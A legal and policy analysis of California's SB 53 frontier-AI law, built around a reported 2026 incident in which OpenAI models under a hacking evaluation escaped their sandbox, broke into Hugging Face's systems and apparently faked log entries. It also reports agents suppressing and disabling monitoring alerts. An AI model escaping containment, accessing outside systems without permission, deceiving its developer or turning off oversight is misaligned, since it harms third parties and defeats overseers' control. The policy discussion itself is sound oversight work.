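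The exception for evaluations helps OpenAI less than some coverage suggested. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI might argue that a test that rewards breaking through security, with the usual safeguards switched off, encourages trickery of every kind. Even so, a test likely to produce a behaviour is not necessarily designed to produce it. It is also debatable whether models attacking another company's live systems were still acting in the context of the test.

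The last requirement is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute's definition of that risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI wrote that the incident implied its models' hacking capabilities "do apply in real-world settings". Evidence against an increased risk is that the models had a narrow aim and that OpenAI has found no sign of broad access to the data of Hugging Face's customers. OpenAI has also stressed that the test ran without the safeguards on its released models, but this is a weaker point because the definition covers developing a model and using it internally as well as releasing it.

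OpenAI's better argument is that the statute requires the model to use deception "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk, so an alarming attack that happened to involve a minor false log entry might not qualify. The statute also gives no baseline for measuring an increase. On the public evidence, a reasonable official could decide either way, depending on why the agents faked the logs and how much the faking revealed about catastrophic risk.

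### The August 2026 hearing

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, OES's deputy director for homeland security, told a joint hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee and its select committee on cybersecurity that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not specify which requirement was missing. OES took this position before the evidence about the logs became public in METR's late-August findings, but it was already working with OpenAI on the incident and may have known more than the public did.

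OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, told the members that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and that he could not give a definite legal classification until the company finished its investigation.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the portal. He did not answer yes or no, but said OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and then gave his view of the threshold. Earlier in the hearing she had said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her doubt is hard for outsiders to resolve because incident reports are confidential, so a company that has had no incidents looks the same as one that has failed to report them.

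Bauer-Kahan also criticized the definition but got part of it wrong. Under the statute, a single injury is enough for a loss of control to count, but she told the witnesses that it counts only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. When they discussed the threshold, neither she nor Snow mentioned deception, the one category that might have covered the incident. Her broader point was right, though, because a cyberattack can be very serious without injuring anyone or causing $1 billion in damage. She thought the state would probably learn more from the companies' voluntary disclosures than from SB 53.

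OES later defended the law's narrow reporting requirement. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the state never meant companies to report "every cybersecurity incident" under SB 53, which is a fair description of the law. But the state could require reports of incidents like the recent ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta without requiring a report of every cybersecurity incident. Snow had told the committees that these incidents differed from the threats OES usually deals with because "there was no attacker", only AI systems acting without human direction. He described them as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously breaking into the live systems of uninvolved businesses.

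Snow acknowledged that the state had learned of these incidents from voluntary disclosures. He said OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change. Attorney General Rob Bonta has separately announced an investigation into the incident, according to Mission Local.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Senator Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because the bill had several triggers.

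The text mostly supports him. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

- a model acts autonomously, other than at a user's request
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or the weights escape or are released by accident
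- technical or administrative controls fail critically
- someone uses a model without authorization to cause or materially enable critical harm

Two of these triggers fit the incident well. OpenAI had asked its models to hack within a test, so their attack on Hugging Face was not at a user's request. The test environment also failed to contain them, which was a critical failure of technical controls. Neither trigger requires deception or injury, and the definition has no exception for evaluations.

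The break-in might not have met the requirement that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, or that the break-in revealed an existing risk without adding to it. The first argument would not have settled the matter, because SB 1047 also counted mass casualties or damage on the same scale caused by autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

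A report would therefore have been likely under SB 1047. The bill's 72-hour reporting period would have started when the company learned of the incident or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. That wording would have made it harder for a company to delay reporting until it had settled every legal question. SB 53 kept a similar test of increased risk but applied it only to deception.

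### How low the threshold should be

The main argument for a lower threshold is that companies and regulators can learn from near misses what to fix before anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face incident, which injured nobody, is good evidence for this. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that OpenAI's disclosure of the incident had prompted her company to review about 141,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organizations. It then stopped the affected tests, notified the organizations and began adding monitoring.

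Voluntary disclosure worked in that instance, but it is not reliable. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May 2026. SB 53 did not require a report of that incident either. A threshold based on harm also fits poorly with the committee's stated aim for the reporting system of identifying and mitigating potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes".

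The usual argument for a high threshold is that a low one would produce too many reports. Thomas McClellan of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, told the hearing that his firm blocks almost 31 billion cyber events a day. Nearly all are routine, and software narrows them down to a few cases that need a person. An agency that received every security event at every AI company could easily overlook the important ones. But this is a stronger reason to define the trigger carefully than to set it high. As far as anyone knows, autonomous break-ins at outside organizations are still rare enough for OES to read every report.

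Confidentiality is a more limited objection. Detailed incident reports might describe weaknesses that attackers could use, and a collection of them would be an attractive target. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests and requires only a short description, so a lower threshold would add to this risk without creating a new one. Companies might also run fewer realistic tests if every escape had to be reported by law, though this effect is harder to measure. Lindsay argued that the lesson of the incident was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing".

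The best compromise is probably a reporting trigger based on what the model did, covering any case in which a frontier model gets into an outside organization's systems without permission, whether or not it deceived its developer or injured anyone. New York's trigger is broader, covering incidents that show an increased risk of critical harm. In their report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make, and write that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

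OpenAI has since proposed something close to this compromise. In an August LinkedIn post cited in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked the state to amend SB 53 to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Developers would also need stronger security to stop models from circumventing internal controls. Mandatory monitoring would also help with the deadlines, because companies have to discover an incident before they can report it.

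Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out the reporting half of the proposal for OpenAI, where he is chief global affairs officer. A developer would have to give "prompt written notice to affected parties" if its model, during development or evaluation, got around another organization's security without authorization and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. The Hugging Face incident would meet that test, but the notice would go to the organization whose systems the model had entered. Lehane supports separate federal reporting rules for other serious incidents, which OpenAI is still working to define. Unless California also required a copy for OES, the state would still depend on the company or the victim to tell it about the incident.

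## Detecting and penalizing a breach

### What a violation can cost

When a company fails to report an incident, or breaks SB 53's rules on publishing and following a framework, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer is liable if it:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or produces one that does not comply with the law
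- makes a false or misleading statement of the kind SB 53 forbids
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its own framework

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Some summaries of the law still give a maximum of $10 million, which comes from the July 2025 draft.

The maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers and 0.005 percent for a company with $20 billion. A single fine is therefore unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain much from an early release, though the publicity might.

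Total fines could far exceed the $1 million maximum for one violation, because section 22757.15 does not explain how to count violations. Suppose a framework promises a certain test before every release, and the company skips it for three models, each on the market for 100 days. A court might count one violation for the broken promise, three for the untested releases or 300 for the days of non-compliance, so the maximum could be $1 million, $3 million or $300 million. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines, which is correct only if a court would count more than one violation.

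The only remedy provided is a monetary penalty. The section does not mention court orders to change a testing programme or withdraw a model. Smaller frontier developers face no penalty under it.

### How a breach could come to light

Because the Legislature cut the audit requirement in 2025, nobody outside a company routinely checks its records against its framework. Outsiders can compare its public documents with each other, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but this can reveal a breach only when the company discloses the facts that contradict its promise. If a framework promises constant monitoring of internal tests and the monitoring fails, the failure may not appear in the system card.

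Journalists and victims can also help detect breaches. Hugging Face discovered the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, and OpenAI has said it learned of its models' part in the attack only when Hugging Face told it. But when a breach harms no one outside the company, there is no victim to report it.

The company may not know about a breach either. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

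The Attorney General can demand documents, including the unredacted copies that SB 53 requires companies to keep. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes the office's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws. But investigators need a reason to look at a particular company, and somebody who works there is often the best source of one.

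### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

SB 53 added a whistleblower section to California's Labor Code, which already had a general one. Both sections require an employee to have reasonable cause to believe the information, but they otherwise differ considerably.

| | SB 53's rule (section 1107.1) | The older rule (section 1102.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Covered employees of frontier developers | Employees in general |
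| What they may disclose | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk | A violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule |
| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Any government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |

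A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and happens to see a falsified test result probably isn't covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

SB 53's whistleblower rule works together with an older California one. Breaking a framework is now unlawful, so an engineer can report it to the state under the older rule. SB 53's own rule matters most when a company is doing something dangerous but legal. Only covered employees are protected when they report such conduct, and their permitted recipients include the Attorney General but, oddly, not the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports.

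Covered employees can enforce SB 53's whistleblower protections themselves by suing over retaliation. If an employee wins, the court can order the company to pay their legal fees. The employee must show that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company, according to a summary of the act by the law firm O'Melveny. The company must give the employee who raised a concern monthly updates on its investigation, and must generally share these disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. From 2027, the Attorney General will publish a yearly report with anonymized information about the disclosures that reach the state.

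### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

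None of the three is publicly known to have made a claim under SB 53. Safety researchers may well be covered employees, depending on their duties, but METR is neither a public authority nor anyone's superior at OpenAI. If Korbak's account is complete and the dispute was only about what the researchers told METR, neither whistleblower rule clearly protects them.

They would have a better case if they had also raised a danger or a violation with their managers and could show that this contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for how they handled information.

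The case exposes a weakness in the law even if OpenAI is entirely right about the facts. Outside evaluators are among the people best placed to understand a technical warning, but the law gives no specific protection to an employee who tells them more than the company allows. This is a reasonable position, since a company that shares unreleased models and security details with an evaluator needs some control over what its staff disclose. A narrower protection could cover employees who warn an evaluator about serious danger, provided the evaluator already has a confidentiality agreement with the company.

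In a letter, the three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the state could lose some of its best sources, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

### The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. His office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court.

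In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, Rijo (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Rijo also notes that Bonta's press release calls all the incidents "cyber incidents", whereas the complaint describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. SB 53 does not require developers to report a loss of control as such if it injures nobody, so the Attorney General had to get the higher figure from OpenAI through an investigation.

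He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing that investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state has yet to prove any of these allegations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. That claim is hard to reconcile with the accusation of obstruction, and the court may have to determine what OpenAI handed over.

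#### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

The suit has two causes of action, one under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Neither is a claim under SB 53. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, quotes Bonta describing the case as an action to enforce "California's consumer protection laws" and abate a nuisance.

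SB 53 could still have played a part, because a plaintiff can base an unfair competition claim on an "unlawful" practice that violates almost any other law. But *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) divides that claim into public nuisance, deceptive acts and unfair acts, and does not list SB 53. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have sued any developer under section 22757.15.

Bonta does rely on OpenAI's safety promises. He alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that one of these policies was the continuous, robust monitoring called for in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Failing to follow a framework is one of SB 53's four grounds for a penalty, so Bonta is making much the same accusation under an older law.

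The remedies probably explain part of this choice. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists court orders to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, restitution, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Section 22757.15 provides only for a penalty. The older law is also easier to use against misleading statements, because the state only has to show that they were likely to deceive people, while SB 53 has a good-faith exception.

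The penalties are harder to compare. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of one maximum penalty under SB 53. But the state could also ask the court to count misleading statements or the people they reached, and ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, calculated by counting individual communications.

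The suit suggests that even without SB 53, the state can punish a company for breaking a published safety promise, much as regulators have long punished companies for breaking their privacy policies. But deception law applies to what a company chooses to say, so a cautious company could avoid the risk by publishing very little. SB 53 removes that option by requiring a framework, although a vague one would be hard to enforce under either law.

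### Proposals for audits, and the laws of other states

An auditor with access to a company's records could detect a breach without relying on leaks or a contested subpoena. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who could do this work. The original version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the Attorney General designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and independence.

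Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 would by itself have restored the annual audit that the Legislature removed from SB 53. AB 1405 does address an obvious weakness of such audits, that the company usually chooses and pays its own auditor. SB 813's legal protection gives developers a stronger incentive to take part, but it also makes an undeserved certificate more harmful, because an injured person would find it harder to win compensation. Audits would also be of limited use while frameworks remain vague.

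Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The version the Legislature passed that June set penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, and also required reports of certain incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

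New York also created an office for AI oversight within its Department of Financial Services. The office may matter more than the higher fine for repeat violations, since specialist staff can learn to spot a misleading framework. California divides the work among three agencies, none of which has the job of checking every framework.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares it with the other two and finds that transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting are the main elements of all three.

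### Federal rules and the threat to state laws

The spread of state laws strengthens the argument for a single federal one. A frontier model is the same product in California and New York, and a company dealing with an escaped model should not have to spend the first three days working out which states' definitions apply. Federal agencies also have classified intelligence and weapons expertise that a state office lacks, which matters for biological and nuclear risks.

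These are good reasons for Congress to pass a law, but weaker reasons to remove state laws before it does. The existing laws are similar enough that a company can mostly comply with them by using one framework and following the shortest reporting deadline. A weak federal law that overrode them could leave the public with less information than it has now.

President Trump has tried to restrict state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. SB 53 could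 face that objection because most of its duties involve disclosure. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, which would take a court ruling or valid federal legislation or regulation.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. Those federal rules need not require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports from developers that choose to follow them. The substitution covers only incident reporting, so a large developer would still have to publish its framework and follow it.
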